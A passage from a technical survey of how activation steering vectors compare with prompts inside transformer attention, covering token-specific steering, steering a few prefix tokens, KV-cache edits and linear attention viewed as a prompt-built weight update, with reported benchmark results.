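How fast a prompt's influence fades in practice must therefore be measured. Xiang ran models on two different prompts followed by the same human-written text, subtracted the hidden states, and averaged the difference over several continuations. This average is the part of the difference that does not depend on the continuation, which is the part a constant vector could best represent. It shrank roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$, where $t$ is the number of tokens since the prompt. In trained Pythia and Qwen models, $\alpha$ was between 0.74 and 0.97 in the first layer and mostly between 0.55 and 0.7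 in the deeper layers. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the average difference falls to about a quarter of its size when $t$ grows tenfold.

The direction of the difference also varied. In untrained Pythia models, the difference pointed the same way whatever the continuation. After training, its overall size in the deeper layers fell more slowly than the common part did ($\alpha$ of 0.52 to 0.57 against 0.58 to 0.67 in layers 6 to 11 of Pythia-160m), so the common part shrank partly because the differences stopped pointing the same way. Xiang's paper is a preprint by an independent researcher, and the largest model measured has 1.5 billion weights.

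The gate seems to change less smoothly in conversations. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tracked the gate, which is the share of attention on the system prompt, in one head of LLaMA2-7B over 12 conversations. It stayed almost level while the model wrote an answer and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. Under uniform attention, it would decline steadily. For the gate to stay level as the context grows, the new tokens must attract little attention, or the later queries must match the prompt better.

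In a separate test of 200 conversations, Li, Liu and colleagues found that the larger LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its system prompt less and less over eight rounds. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites more recent work by Robinette and colleagues that found a similar decline in several model architectures. A steering vector stays the same size, so it imitates a prompt poorly late in a long conversation, but someone who wants the behavior to last may prefer it.

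The gate $\lambda$ alone is not a reliable measure of influence. The shift also depends on $\Delta h - h$, so a large gate can go with a small shift. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) treats falling attention to the prompt as a sign that a model is losing track of its instructions. Xiang warns that attention weights alone can mislead, because many trained models put a lot of attention on the first token of a text, whatever it is. This "attention sink" carries little that is specific to the prompt.

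### Adding up heads and layers

Each head has its own gate, so a layer's total shift could change direction from token to token even if every head shifted its output in a fixed direction. Suppose one head shifts its output along $(1,0)$ and another along $(0,1)$. A token with gates of 0.8 and 0.2 gets a total shift of $(0.8, 0.2)$, and a token with gates of 0.2 and 0.8 gets $(0.2, 0.8)$, which is 62° away from the first. The layer's shift can therefore vary between tokens even if one head's gate is the same for all of them.

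In *Mimic In-Context Learning for Multimodal Tasks*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025) built MimIC, a replacement for prompts, from the gated identity. They replaced $\Delta h - h$ with one trained vector $v$ per head and $\ln Z_P$ with a trained linear function of the query, and computed $Z_C$ from the real context. The shift therefore has a fixed direction within each head, but its size still depends on the query and falls as the context grows. They trained MimIC to bring the hidden states of a model without examples close to those of the same model with examples in its prompt.

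Idefics-9b, a model that takes images and text as input, correctly answered 59.6% of the questions in a visual question-answering test with MimIC and 56.2% with a prompt of 32 worked examples. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the shift's query-dependent size with one trained constant per head, the score fell only to 58.0%, still higher than with the 32 examples.

On the same task, the average distance from the hidden states of the 32-example run was 43.0 with no examples and 30.2 with MimIC. MimIC closed about 30% of the gap but scored higher than the prompt it imitated, so a good task score is weak evidence that a method reproduces what a prompt does inside the model.

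Above the first layer, Xiang separates a *direct* path, in which a token attends to the prompt, from a *relay* path, in which it attends to tokens after the prompt that already carry information from it. The shift at a deep layer therefore also depends on which intermediate tokens a token attends to, even if its own gate on the prompt is close to zero.

### Measuring the shift in a full model

Heyman and Vandeputte (ICML 2026) measured these shifts in complete language models. They first let a model write a response with a steering instruction in its prompt. Then they fed it the same response twice, once after the prompt with the instruction and once after the prompt without it, and subtracted the hidden states token by token. If the two responses had differed, part of the difference in hidden states would have come from the different words.

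They define two versions of the difference. The *accumulated* intervention at layer 16 is the total difference that the instruction has made by that layer. It corresponds to the full shift $o - h^0$ of the previous section, carried through the MLPs as well. The *local* intervention is the difference that one layer adds. They compute it by feeding the layer the hidden states from the prompted run, with those of the steering prompt replaced by hidden states from the unprompted run. This roughly isolates the term $\lambda(\Delta h - h)$, summed over heads.

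Constant steering assumes that the shift has the same direction and the same size at every token, and the assumption about size clearly failed. In Llama-3.2-3B, an instruction to be sycophantic produced large interventions at some tokens and barely any at others. The large ones came at sentence boundaries and at what Heyman and Vandeputte call branching points, where the response could become sycophantic or not. They report similar behavior for other traits and models, though they show it mainly with heat maps of sampled responses instead of a summary statistic.

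The local interventions also varied by layer. Layers where they were very small, except at the first few tokens of the question, alternated with more active layers. For eight of nine combinations of model and trait, earlier researchers had found by trial that single-layer steering worked best at the last layer with a large local intervention or the layer right after it. This is some evidence that these measurements capture something relevant to steering.

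### A steering vector with a coefficient for each token

Heyman and Vandeputte kept the assumption of one direction and dropped the assumption of equal size. Their *Prompt Steering Replacement*, or PSR, changes a hidden state $A$ to

$$A + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(A \cdot w + b)\,z.$$

Here $z$ is a steering vector, $\alpha$ is an overall strength, and the trained vector $w$ and number $b$ determine how strongly to steer each token. The gated identity gives a reason to expect this to work, because a token's query helps set the gate and is computed from the token's hidden state. The match is imperfect because the gate also depends on the rest of the context through $Z_C$, and a PSR can account for that context only as far as the token's hidden state reflects it.

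They trained PSRs in two ways. One minimises the mean squared error (MSE) between the steered and prompted hidden states. The other maximises the likelihood of the prompted response without using the hidden states. For the persona and instruction tests, they trained only on examples where the prompt had worked, so a PSR can steer more reliably than the prompt it learned from.

The table shows how methods trained with MSE perform on two benchmarks. The persona test steers models towards being evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. Its scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how strongly the trait appears when the text is as coherent as prompted text. AxBench covers 500 concepts per model and scores responses from 0 to 2 for showing the concept, reading fluently and answering the question.

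| Method | Persona, Llama-3.2-3B | Persona, Llama-3.1-8B | Persona, Qwen2.5-7B | AxBench, Gemma-2-2B | AxBench, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| Token-specific, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 | 0.367 | 0.896 |
| Constant, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Token-specific, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 | 0.871 | 1.120 |
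| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 0.720 | 1.054 |

Letting the strength vary by token helped a lot in the persona test when steering at a single layer. The common method of subtracting average hidden states and adding the difference at one layer scored 28.9, 30.2 and 34.8 on the three persona models, much worse than either trained method. At a fixed coherence of 80 out of 100, a less demanding standard, single-layer token-specific steering scored 91.1, 98.8 and 83.3, compared with 79.3, 89.0 and 71.6 for constant steering.

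With steering at every layer, the advantage nearly disappeared in the persona test, and constant steering did slightly better on the smaller Llama model. The layers above a constant addition respond to it differently for different tokens, so a set of constant additions can produce a total shift that varies between tokens. These results are therefore consistent with the finding that prompts act unevenly.

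On AxBench, the token-specific method at all layers had the highest score of the methods compared. For the 2B model, the concept score rose from 0.72 with prompting to 1.06, but relevance to the question fell from 1.76 to 1.43. At one layer of that model, likelihood training raised the constant method's score to 0.504 and the token-specific method's score to 0.618.

The largest differences came on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a script can check, such as avoiding commas. These are the percentages of instructions about format that the models followed, with likelihood training:

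| Method | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering or instruction | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| Constant, one layer | 11.6 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
| Token-specific, one layer | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| Constant, all layers | 61.9 | 36.9 | 69.2 | 50.4 |
| Token-specific, all layers | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Prompting | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |

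Constant steering at one layer achieved almost nothing on three of the four models. Heyman and Vandeputte fixed the overall strength at 1 for both kinds of steering, and tuning it might have narrowed the gap. But varying the strength from token to token is not enough alone. An earlier method by Stolfo and colleagues also does this, but it is meant to leave the same amount of the steering direction in every hidden state. In Heyman and Vandeputte's reproduction, models steered with that method followed between 19.8% and 39.1% of the instructions.

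Adding the single-layer token-specific steering method to the written instruction raised accuracy to between 83.2% and 93.1%, but somewhat reduced coherence for most of the models.

### Further from the prompt at first, closer later

Heyman and Vandeputte also tested how closely each method reproduces the prompted hidden states. With $\Delta_{\text{prompt}}$ for the accumulated intervention of the prompt and $\Delta_{\text{steer}}$ for that of the steering method, their relative error for a token is

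$$\frac{\lVert \Delta_{\text{prompt}} - \Delta_{\text{steer}} \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_{\text{prompt}} \rVert}.$$

The 33% and 100% in the toy example are errors of this kind. The error is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 for doing nothing, but it can exceed 1. For example, if we add the shift for $q$ to the output for $q'$, the addition is three times as long as it should be, so the error is 2.

Single-layer steering gave an error above 1 at the layer where it added its vector, meaning that the hidden states there were further from the prompted ones than without steering. The error dropped below 1 in later layers. By layer 26 of Llama-3.2-3B, ten layers after the intervention, the strength of constant steering's effect had begun to vary between tokens in the same pattern as the prompt's effect.

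The early overshoot probably occurs because a prompt acts in every layer, while a vector added at a single layer has to supply the whole effect at once. The later recovery suggests that the remaining layers partly redistribute the uniform shift to the tokens where the prompt would have acted. The vector can therefore look like a good imitation of the prompt at the output even though it looks like a bad one at the layer where it was added.

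Token-specific steering at all layers, trained with MSE, came closest to the prompt. From layer 10 of Llama-3.2-3B onwards, its error was lower than the error between two differently worded instructions for the same trait. Averaging may partly explain this, because each PSR learned from five instructions per trait, and the average of five points is usually closer to each of them than they are to one another.

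When applied at all layers, constant and token-specific steering both produced hidden states close to the prompted ones in the later layers, but the two methods' vectors for the same layer had little in common. Heyman and Vandeputte conclude that such a vector does not necessarily reflect what the prompt does in that layer. To study one layer, they recommend replacing only that layer's intervention in an otherwise prompted run.

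### Where one direction was not enough

A PSR adds multiples of one vector at each layer, so it is a rank-one intervention. On IFEval, training with MSE barely reduced the error for several types of instruction. Heyman and Vandeputte take this to suggest that the prompt's effect there does not lie along one direction, as in the toy example with two prompt tokens. Training for likelihood usually worked better on this benchmark, and at one layer of Phi-3-mini it raised accuracy from 29.3% to 62.8%. Likelihood training can succeed where MSE fails because it only requires the model to produce the right words, however the activations change.

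Some instructions contain a number or phrase that changes from case to case, such as "include two sections" or "include three". A single vector for "use sections" cannot represent how many. When Heyman and Vandeputte removed the five instruction types like this, token-specific steering at all layers beat prompting on three of the four models, but prompting still scored higher on Gemma-2-9B (85.4% against 78.1%). They suggest low-rank interventions with several directions as a next step.

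Other researchers vary the steering strength for different reasons. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, a LessWrong post, argues that steering every token by the same amount damages a model's capabilities, and proposes steering a token only when its hidden state falls on the misaligned side. Zhu and Zhu describe a rule that steers weakly when a trial push hardly changes the next-token probabilities, and a simpler schedule that steers only the first few positions.

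## Steering an existing token to imitate an added prompt token

A steering vector also affects later tokens indirectly, by changing the key and value of the token it is added to. A prompt also affects later tokens through its keys and values. Each later token's query determines how much of the vector's effect it receives, so one fixed vector can produce different shifts for different tokens.

### When one steered token can replace a prompt token

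Zhu and Zhu worked out when this imitation is exact at a single head. Take a text whose last token has hidden state $h_t$, append one prompt token with hidden state $h_p$, and consider a later token with query $q$. Let $a_t$ and $a_p$ be the unnormalised attention weights of the two tokens. Together they add $a_t + a_p$ to the denominator of the attention average and $a_t v_t + a_p v_p$ to its numerator. If we delete the prompt token and add a vector $r$ to $h_t$, the last token makes both contributions by itself as long as its new weight and value are

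$$a_t' = a_t + a_p, \qquad v_t' = \frac{a_t v_t + a_p v_p}{a_t + a_p}.$$

Values are linear in the hidden state, so moving $h_t$ a fraction $a_p/(a_t+a_p)$ of the way towards $h_p$ gives the right value. This also changes the key, usually by the wrong amount to give the correct attention weight. Correcting the weight requires a direction $z$ that the value matrix maps to zero ($W_V z = 0$) but that changes how well the token's key matches the query ($q \cdot W_K z \neq 0$). By the theorem, some $r$ gives an exact match whenever such a direction exists.

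The condition is mild. If hidden states have 4,096 numbers and a head's values have 128, changing the hidden state along at least 3,968 independent directions has no effect on the head's value. The condition holds if any of these directions affects the match with $q$.

In the toy example, let each hidden state be the key followed by the value, so the context token is $(0,0,1,0)$ and the prompt token is $(\ln 3,0,0,2)$. For $q = (1,0)$ their weights are 1 and 3, so the steered token needs a weight of 4 and a value of $(0.25, 1.5)$. Adding $r = (\ln 4, 0, -0.75, 1.5)$ to the context token produces this weight and value.

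But the steered token is now the only token, so the softmax gives it all the attention, whatever its key, and the head returns $(0.25, 1.5)$ for every query. This matches the prompted output for $q$ but not for $q' = (-1,0)$, where the prompted output was $(0.75, 0.5)$.

If we add another context token, with key $(0,0)$ and value $(2,0)$, the output depends on the steered token's attention weight. The prompted and steered heads both return $(0.6, 1.2)$ for $q$. Changing only the steered token's value, and not its key, would give $(1.125, 0.75)$. For $q'$, the steered head returns about $(1.65, 0.30)$ and the prompted one $(1.29, 0.29)$. The steered output now varies with the query, but at $q'$ it differs from the prompted output by slightly more than the prompt itself changes the output.

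If the match holds at a query, it still holds after adding any number of context tokens, provided those tokens have the same keys and values in both runs. The steered token and the prompt then lose influence at the same rate as the text grows.

### Which other queries still match

The vector $r$ depends on $q$, so it may not work for the next token. It works for any query that leaves two ratios unchanged: the prompt token's weight relative to the last token's, and the last token's weight after steering relative to its weight before. These ratios depend on the query only through its dot products with $k_p - k_t$ and $W_K r$, so the match is exact for any new query whose difference from $q$ is orthogonal to both vectors.

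If queries have $d_k$ components, this *matching set* has $d_k - 2$ or $d_k - 1$ dimensions. In the toy example, both vectors lie along the first axis, so every query of the form $(1, y)$ matches. The distance from $q'$ to this set is 2.

With $d_k = 128$, a set of 126 dimensions sounds large, but a query drawn at random almost never falls exactly inside it. Two particular products have to come out right. One of them measures how strongly the query prefers the prompt token to the last token, and there is little reason to expect later tokens to agree on that. What matters more in practice is how fast the error grows outside the set. If $\rho$ is a query's distance from the set and $D$ is the largest distance between any two of the original values, then

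$$\lVert o_{\text{steer}} - o_{\text{prompt}} \rVert \;\le\; \min\left\{ D,\ \frac{D\,\big(2\lVert k_p - k_t\rVert + \lVert W_K r\rVert\big)}{4\sqrt{d_k}}\,\rho \right\}.$$

The bound grows linearly with distance until it reaches $D$. It can't exceed $D$ because both outputs are averages of the same set of values. The 4 in the denominator comes from the logistic function, whose slope is never more than one quarter. With a single context token, only the error in the steered value counts. For $q'$, that part of the bound is 1.23 and the actual error is 1.12.

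### Longer prompts and more steered positions

Zhu and Zhu also prove a version for $m$ prompt tokens and $k$ steered tokens, where every steered token receives the same vector. The condition on $z$ is unchanged. The construction gives the steered tokens, as a group, the same total weight and average value that the steered and prompt tokens had together.

The matching set is smaller because a new query must now preserve the relative weights of all $k + m$ tokens as well as the effect of steering. Each token can add an independent key direction, so the set is guaranteed to have at least $d_k - k - m$ dimensions. For 128-dimensional queries, four prompt tokens and four steered tokens guarantee 120 dimensions. With 100 prompt tokens and 28 steered tokens, the number can fall to zero, which leaves only $q$ itself. The error bound is also looser, with a factor of 9 on the largest key difference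 instead of 2. By these results, steering more positions with the same vector doesn't make the imitation more robust. But the results give only sufficient conditions, so a smaller guaranteed set doesn't prove that the true error is larger.

### One layer, one head and fixed states

The theorems compare two calculations in which the token whose output the head computes has the same hidden state, as does every context token before steering. The proofs leave out normalisation and position numbers. In a real run, the prompt and the steering would each have changed these hidden states at lower layers, and the generated words would soon differ too. Zhu and Zhu suggest that one could look for a separate vector at each layer, but they do not prove that such vectors would reproduce a full prompted run.

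Even within one layer, a single vector has to produce the right weight and value in every head. With 32 heads of 128 numbers each, this puts 4,128 conditions (one weight and 128 value numbers per head) on a vector of 4,096 numbers.

Zhu and Zhu give an example where steering the last token cannot reproduce the effect of a prompt token. Each hidden state has two numbers. One head uses the first as the key and the second as the value, and the other head swaps them. The last token and the prompt token are both $(-1,-1)$, and one other token is $(0,0)$. With the prompt token, both heads output about $-0.42$. To produce the same outputs without it, the last token needs a more negative value or a better-matching key in each head, but making the value more negative in one head makes the key match worse in the other. Some steering vector works for each head separately, but no single vector works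 for both.

Matching the layer's output exactly is a weaker requirement than matching each head's output, because the heads' errors can cancel when the output matrix combines them. When Zhu and Zhu replace the output matrix in this example with one that adds the two heads' outputs, an exact match becomes possible.

### Testing the geometry in OLMo 3 7B

Zhu and Zhu checked these predictions on 100 examples in OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose attention does include normalisation and position information. The dimension of the matching set fell as they added prompt tokens or steered tokens. This result is almost guaranteed, since adding key vectors cannot reduce the number of directions they span.

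The next, more informative test appended four prompt tokens, steered one input token and three generated ones, and fitted a vector that approximately matched the prompted attention output at a reference query. The query was then perturbed, either in directions leading out of the matching set or in random directions. The error was very small on the matching set and grew as the query moved away from it, so the results support the theory reasonably well despite the omissions in the proofs. However, the perturbations were artificial, and the test doesn't show how far the queries of real later tokens lie from the matching set.

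In the last test, they varied the token counts and measured the error directly. They either lengthened the prompt while steering only the last input token, or steered more positions while keeping a single prompt token. In both cases, the error tended to grow with the number of tokens.

### Fewer positions at greater strength

A user who steers fewer tokens can partly make up for it by steering harder. Suppose we add $\lambda r$ at a set $S$ of positions and want the same effect on a later token from position $j$ alone. The required strength is

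$$\beta^* = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i}{a_j}.$$

If ten positions get equal attention, steering only one of them takes ten times the strength needed when steering all ten. If two positions get a quarter and three quarters of the attention, steering only the first takes four times the strength needed when steering both. The formula makes both kinds of steering change the attention-weighted average of the values by the same amount. It is exact when the steering vector $r$ does not alter the attention weights. Otherwise, the error is bounded by a term proportional to the change in attention score that $r$ causes.

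In OLMo 3 7B, Zhu and Zhu compared steering 128 positions at strength 0.1 with steering one position at various strengths. Of the strengths they tried, $\beta^*$ gave the smallest average difference in attention output. But $\beta^*$ depends on the query, and matching the attention output of full steering could also mean matching its side effects. They instead chose strengths for the behavioral experiments by trial.

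### Steering one token, five tokens or all of them

These experiments test *Prefix Steering*, which steers only the last input token and sometimes the first few generated tokens. Zhu and Zhu computed the steering vectors with the common method of subtracting average hidden states for two sets of examples, rather than deriving them from the theorem. The theorem motivates the experiments but does not predict their results. Zhu and Zhu also compared a safety vector computed this way with one fitted to reproduce a prompt's attention output, and found positive cosine similarity at the layers they tested. They call the two directions "highly correlated" in the main text but describe only "partial directional alignment" in the appendix, which is the safer reading.

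The experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion weights and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. The tasks were refusing harmful requests, writing with positive sentiment, writing politely, and giving the final answer to a maths problem either in a LaTeX box or in plain text. Steering either added a vector to the hidden state or used COAST, which turns the hidden state to a chosen angle from the vector without changing the hidden state's length. A language model judged whether responses showed the target behavior. Capability was measured by accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, or on the maths problems.

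Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the control of full steering and damaged capability less. Steering one token generally preserved more capability than steering five, but gave less control. Full steering still gave the strongest control in some settings. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering was stronger on refusals and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that models already tend to box mathematical answers, so a prompt asking for plain text has to overcome that tendency.

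In a separate comparison on OLMo 3 7B, gradually weakening the vector or adapting its strength did not consistently beat stopping early. The strengths available for additive steering were 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average length of a hidden state. These values are so far apart that a strength between them may have worked better for full steering.

Full steering uses the direct and indirect routes together. It changes each new token's own hidden state, and it leaves a growing number of steered tokens for later ones to attend to. *Improving Activation Steering*, a project page for a paper submitted to NeurIPS 2026, calls this build-up "KV-cache contamination" and attributes a loss of coherence over several turns of dialogue to it. ("KV cache" is the usual name for stored keys and values.)

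How a brief intervention keeps working is still unknown. After one token was steered, a model responded to a request for drug-synthesis steps with "Sorry" and went on to refuse. The altered keys and values may have sustained the refusal, or the word "Sorry" may have been enough, since a text that begins that way usually continues as a refusal. The second explanation fits the formatting tasks less well, because the model reasons at length before it writes the final line, but the reasoning text could still pass the effect on to that line. Zhu and Zhu state that their experiments do not distinguish between these mechanisms, and that their theory does not establish equivalence during free generation. One could test the two separately by letting the model write the first few words, recomputing the stored keys and values without the vector, and then letting the model continue.

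### Vectors trained for a few input tokens

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, trained vectors specifically for this route. Their *prompt-only* vectors act on a few input tokens and never on generated text. They trained each vector together with its strength, so users don't have to search for one afterwards. Steering the first two and last two input tokens gave the best balance between concept expression and response quality on all three models. Steering the whole input expressed the target concept more strongly but made the responses worse.

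On AxBench, four-token steering with the better of two training objectives scored 0.803 on Gemma-2-2B, 0.905 on Gemma-2-9B and 1.102 on Qwen2.5-32B. Steering every token with vectors trained the same way scored 0.769, 0.886 and 0.982, and prompting scored 0.698, 1.075 and 1.060. The difference in side effects was much larger. For vectors trained with the simpler objective, the table shows accuracy on a small set of arithmetic problems and the AxBench score when the user told the model to avoid the concept.

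| Method | Arithmetic, Gemma-2-9B (%) | Arithmetic, Qwen2.5-32B (%) | Contrary request, Gemma-2-9B | Contrary request, Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 93.0 | 97.0 | – | – |
| Prompting | 88.6 | 93.4 | 0.080 | 0.125 |
| Every token | 8.6 | 6.6 | 0.791 | 0.914 |
| Every token, half strength | 75.2 | 82.0 | 0.124 | 0.149 |
| Four input tokens | 68.4 | 78.2 | 0.582 | 0.707 |

Halving the strength of full steering restored most of the arithmetic but left little control. Contrary user requests nearly cancelled a written instruction, but the steered tokens kept much of their effect. Steering can therefore behave differently from a prompt even when it also acts through attention.

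The arithmetic problems came with worked examples that brought the input to about 1,000 tokens, so they also test whether steering four tokens still has an effect in a long text. On Gemma-2-2B, the score for expressing the concept was 0.33 with four-token steering and 1.18 with full steering. On Qwen2.5-32B, the two scores were almost equal, at about 1.02. The small model's result could be explained by the other tokens competing with the steered ones for attention, but competition alone doesn't explain why the large model was unaffected.

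Bao and colleagues argue that ordinary steering vectors, including differences of averages, can't simply be applied to a few input tokens instead. Their evidence is that vectors trained for the two uses have cosine similarities below 0.25. Zhu and Zhu did apply ordinary steering vectors this way and report good results. Both findings can hold because a vector can work without being the best one for its position. Zhu and Zhu also tuned the strength for each behavior, which Bao and colleagues wanted to avoid, and tested broad behaviors instead of AxBench's narrow concepts.

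Bao (2026) points out in *Training Prompt-only Steering Vectors in a Principled Manner*, a blog post about the same work, that the first and last tokens of a chat input are mostly fixed markers that the software inserts around every message. Their hidden states hardly differ between inputs. For one concept, Bao compared a prompt-only vector with a method whose added vector depends on the hidden state, and the learned directions had cosine similarities above 0.96. The token-specific coefficients that Heyman and Vandeputte found useful for steering generated text may therefore help little at these positions.

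### Changing keys or values alone

Zhu and Zhu's construction always raises the steered token's attention score at $q$, because the token must receive the prompt's share of attention as well as its own. This takes attention away from the rest of the text, as a prompt would. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik argue in *Don't Lose Focus* that such shifts in attention are a main reason steering harms reasoning and retrieval. Their method restricts the steering vector so that attention to a small set of important tokens stays nearly the same. In a case study of one instruction, Bao and colleagues found that steering every token moved attention towards the first token of the text, while steering four tokens changed attention much less.

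Other researchers edit the stored keys and values directly. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes a single change to the cache that gives small models the reasoning style of larger ones. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* changes only the keys of text that a user has highlighted, which increases the attention that text receives and leaves its values unchanged.

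*Knowledge Packs* (2026) does the opposite and changes only the values. On 15 coding tasks, this had about half the effect of putting the same text in the prompt (1.93–2.47 against 3.67–3.80). In the toy example with two context tokens, changing the value without the key moved the output only part of the way, which suggests there would be a shortfall here too. The comparison covers only coding style, and the unchanged keys may not be the only cause of the shortfall.

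## Linear attention as a weight update built from the prompt

A softmax head has to store every key and value of the prompt, because the softmax weighs them differently for each new query. *Linear attention* drops the softmax and uses the plain products $q \cdot k_j$ as weights. The head can then combine the prompt's keys and values into a single matrix in advance. Adding that matrix to a layer's weights has the same algebraic form as training the layer on examples.

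### A trained layer as attention over its training examples

Take a layer that computes $y = Wx$ and train it by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers a loss fastest. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output on the training input $x_t$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $W$ is the outer product $g_t x_t^\top$. With a learning rate $\eta$, the step adds $e_t x_t^\top$ to the weights, where $e_t = -\eta g_t$ is the error signal. After $T$ inputs the weights are

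$$W = W_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t x_t^\top,$$

and for a new input $x$ the layer computes

$$Wx = W_0 x + \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\,(x_t \cdot x).$$

The last sum is linear attention, with the new input as the query, the training inputs as the keys, and the error signals as the values. This second way of writing the layer is called its *dual form*. In *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022) point out that this form is exact for any linear layer trained by gradient descent, even deep inside a network.

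They also say none of the mathematics is new and trace it to Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoer, who described both forms of the perceptron in 1964. The perceptron is an early classifier that adds misclassified training inputs to its weights or subtracts them, so its weight vector is a weighted sum of those inputs.

The same sum also appears in work on networks that change their own weights. In the early 1990s Schmidhuber proposed *fast-weight programmers*, in which a "slow" network with ordinary trained weights adds outer products to the weight matrix of a "fast" network as it reads the input. Ba and colleagues connected these to attention in 2016, and in 2020 Katharopoulos and colleagues used the conversion to reduce the computation transformers need on long sequences. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) then showed that linear attention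 and fast-weight programmers are equivalent apart from normalisation.

The dual form takes a lot of computing resources to use. When Irie and colleagues trained a small network to recognise digits, 3,000 steps on batches of 128 images produced 384,000 keys and values for each layer. They then trained a network on digits followed by pictures of clothing, and its accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45%. In the dual form, the sum still includes all the digit examples. Accuracy fell because the test digits also matched the clothing examples, whose error signals interfered.

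### The matrix that a prompt adds

For a prompt, we run the identity in the other direction and turn attention into a weight matrix. With prompt tokens $P$ and remaining context $C$, a linear-attention head computes

$$o(q) = \sum_{j \in C} v_j\,(k_j \cdot q) + \sum_{j \in P} v_j\,(k_j \cdot q) = (W_C + W_P)\,q, \qquad W_P = \sum_{j \in P} v_j k_j^\top.$$

$W_P$ does not depend on the query. If we delete the prompt and add $W_P$, every later query gets the output it would have had with the prompt, so the equivalence is uniform. In terms of the token's hidden state $x$, the prompt adds the fixed linear map $W_P W_Q$ to the head.

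The match extends to a whole model with linear attention if we add the right matrix to every head at every layer. The argument and conditions are the same as for a stored prefix.

The rank of $W_P$ is at most the number of prompt tokens, and its dimensions don't depend on the prompt's length. In a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer, each with 128 dimensions, these matrices contain about 16.8 million numbers in total. Stored keys and values contain the same number at 64 prompt tokens.

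In the toy example, the prompt's key is $(\ln 3, 0)$ and its value is $(0,2)$, so

$$W_P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} \ln 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2\ln 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2.20 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

| Query | Softmax: output without prompt | Softmax: shift | Linear: output without prompt | Linear: shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
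| $q = (1,0)$ | (1, 0) | (−0.75, 1.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 2.20) |
| $q' = (-1,0)$ | (1, 0) | (−0.25, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, −2.20) |

Without the softmax, linear attention ignores the context token in this example because its key is zero, whereas the softmax turned its score of zero into a positive weight. Weights can also be negative, so $q'$ gets the prompt's value with its sign reversed. The prompt doesn't take attention away from the context, and adding more context doesn't dilute the prompt's effect. The shift has no upper limit, since doubling the query doubles the shift, whereas a softmax output is always a weighted average of the values.

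The prompt is exactly equivalent to one weight change here, but for these two tokens no constant steering vector approximates its effect better than leaving the head alone. The two linear shifts cancel, so the constant vector with the smallest squared error is zero.

Many linear transformers keep a form of normalisation. Like PrefixMemory-Tuning, they apply a function $\phi$ to keys and queries, but they also add up $z = \sum_j \phi(k_j)$ alongside the matrix and divide the output by $z \cdot \phi(q)$. The prompt then adds a fixed matrix and a fixed vector to what the head stores, but the division brings back the gate:

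$$\lambda = \frac{z_P \cdot \phi(q)}{(z_P + z_C)\cdot \phi(q)}.$$

If linear attention divides its output by the sum of the attention weights, a stored object of fixed size can still replace the prompt, but adding a matrix to the head's weights is no longer enough. Schlag and colleagues found that they could drop this division in language modelling if they normalised each key and query separately. The prompt's effect can then again be written as a matrix added to the weights.

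The fixed size also limits what the matrix can hold. It can return one value without mixing in others only if that value's key is orthogonal to the other keys, and a 128-dimensional space can hold at most 128 mutually orthogonal keys. Schlag and colleagues expect retrieval errors when there are more keys than that. A softmax head avoids this limit because it keeps every key-value pair separately.

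### When a weight update is a gradient step

Any matrix can be written as a sum of outer products, usually in many ways, so we can't tell from this form how $W_P$ was produced. We can therefore call $W_P$ a weight update without implying much about learning. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025), a primer on these models, compares the additive rule to Hebbian learning. The rule strengthens the link between a key and a value that occur together, regardless of what the matrix already returns for that key.

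We can describe every such update as gradient descent by choosing a suitable loss. Adding $v k^\top$ is one step on the loss $-v \cdot (Wk)$, which falls as the component of $Wk$ along $v$ grows. But this loss has no minimum and contains no prediction error, so the step is just as large when $W$ already maps $k$ to $v$.

For the squared error $\tfrac12\lVert v - Wk\rVert^2$, the step is

$$\Delta W = \eta\,(v - Wk)\,k^\top.$$

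Here the outer product contains the prediction error, so a matrix that already gives the right answer doesn't change. The claim that a prompt performs gradient descent on a task therefore needs evidence that the values attention adds up are errors on that task. A single step from $W = 0$ can't provide that evidence, because the error then equals $v$ and both rules make the same change.

Schlag and colleagues built the error-correcting rule into an attention layer, in a design now known as DeltaNet. Leaving out $\phi$, each token changes the matrix to

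$$W_i = W_{i-1} + \beta_i\,(v_i - W_{i-1}k_i)\,k_i^\top,$$

where the layer computes the step size $\beta_i$, between 0 and 1, from the token. Because each write depends on what the matrix already holds, the prompt's contribution no longer stays fixed. Let $D_i$ be the matrix with the prompt minus the matrix without it, and suppose the later tokens have the same keys, values and step sizes in both runs. Subtracting the two updates gives

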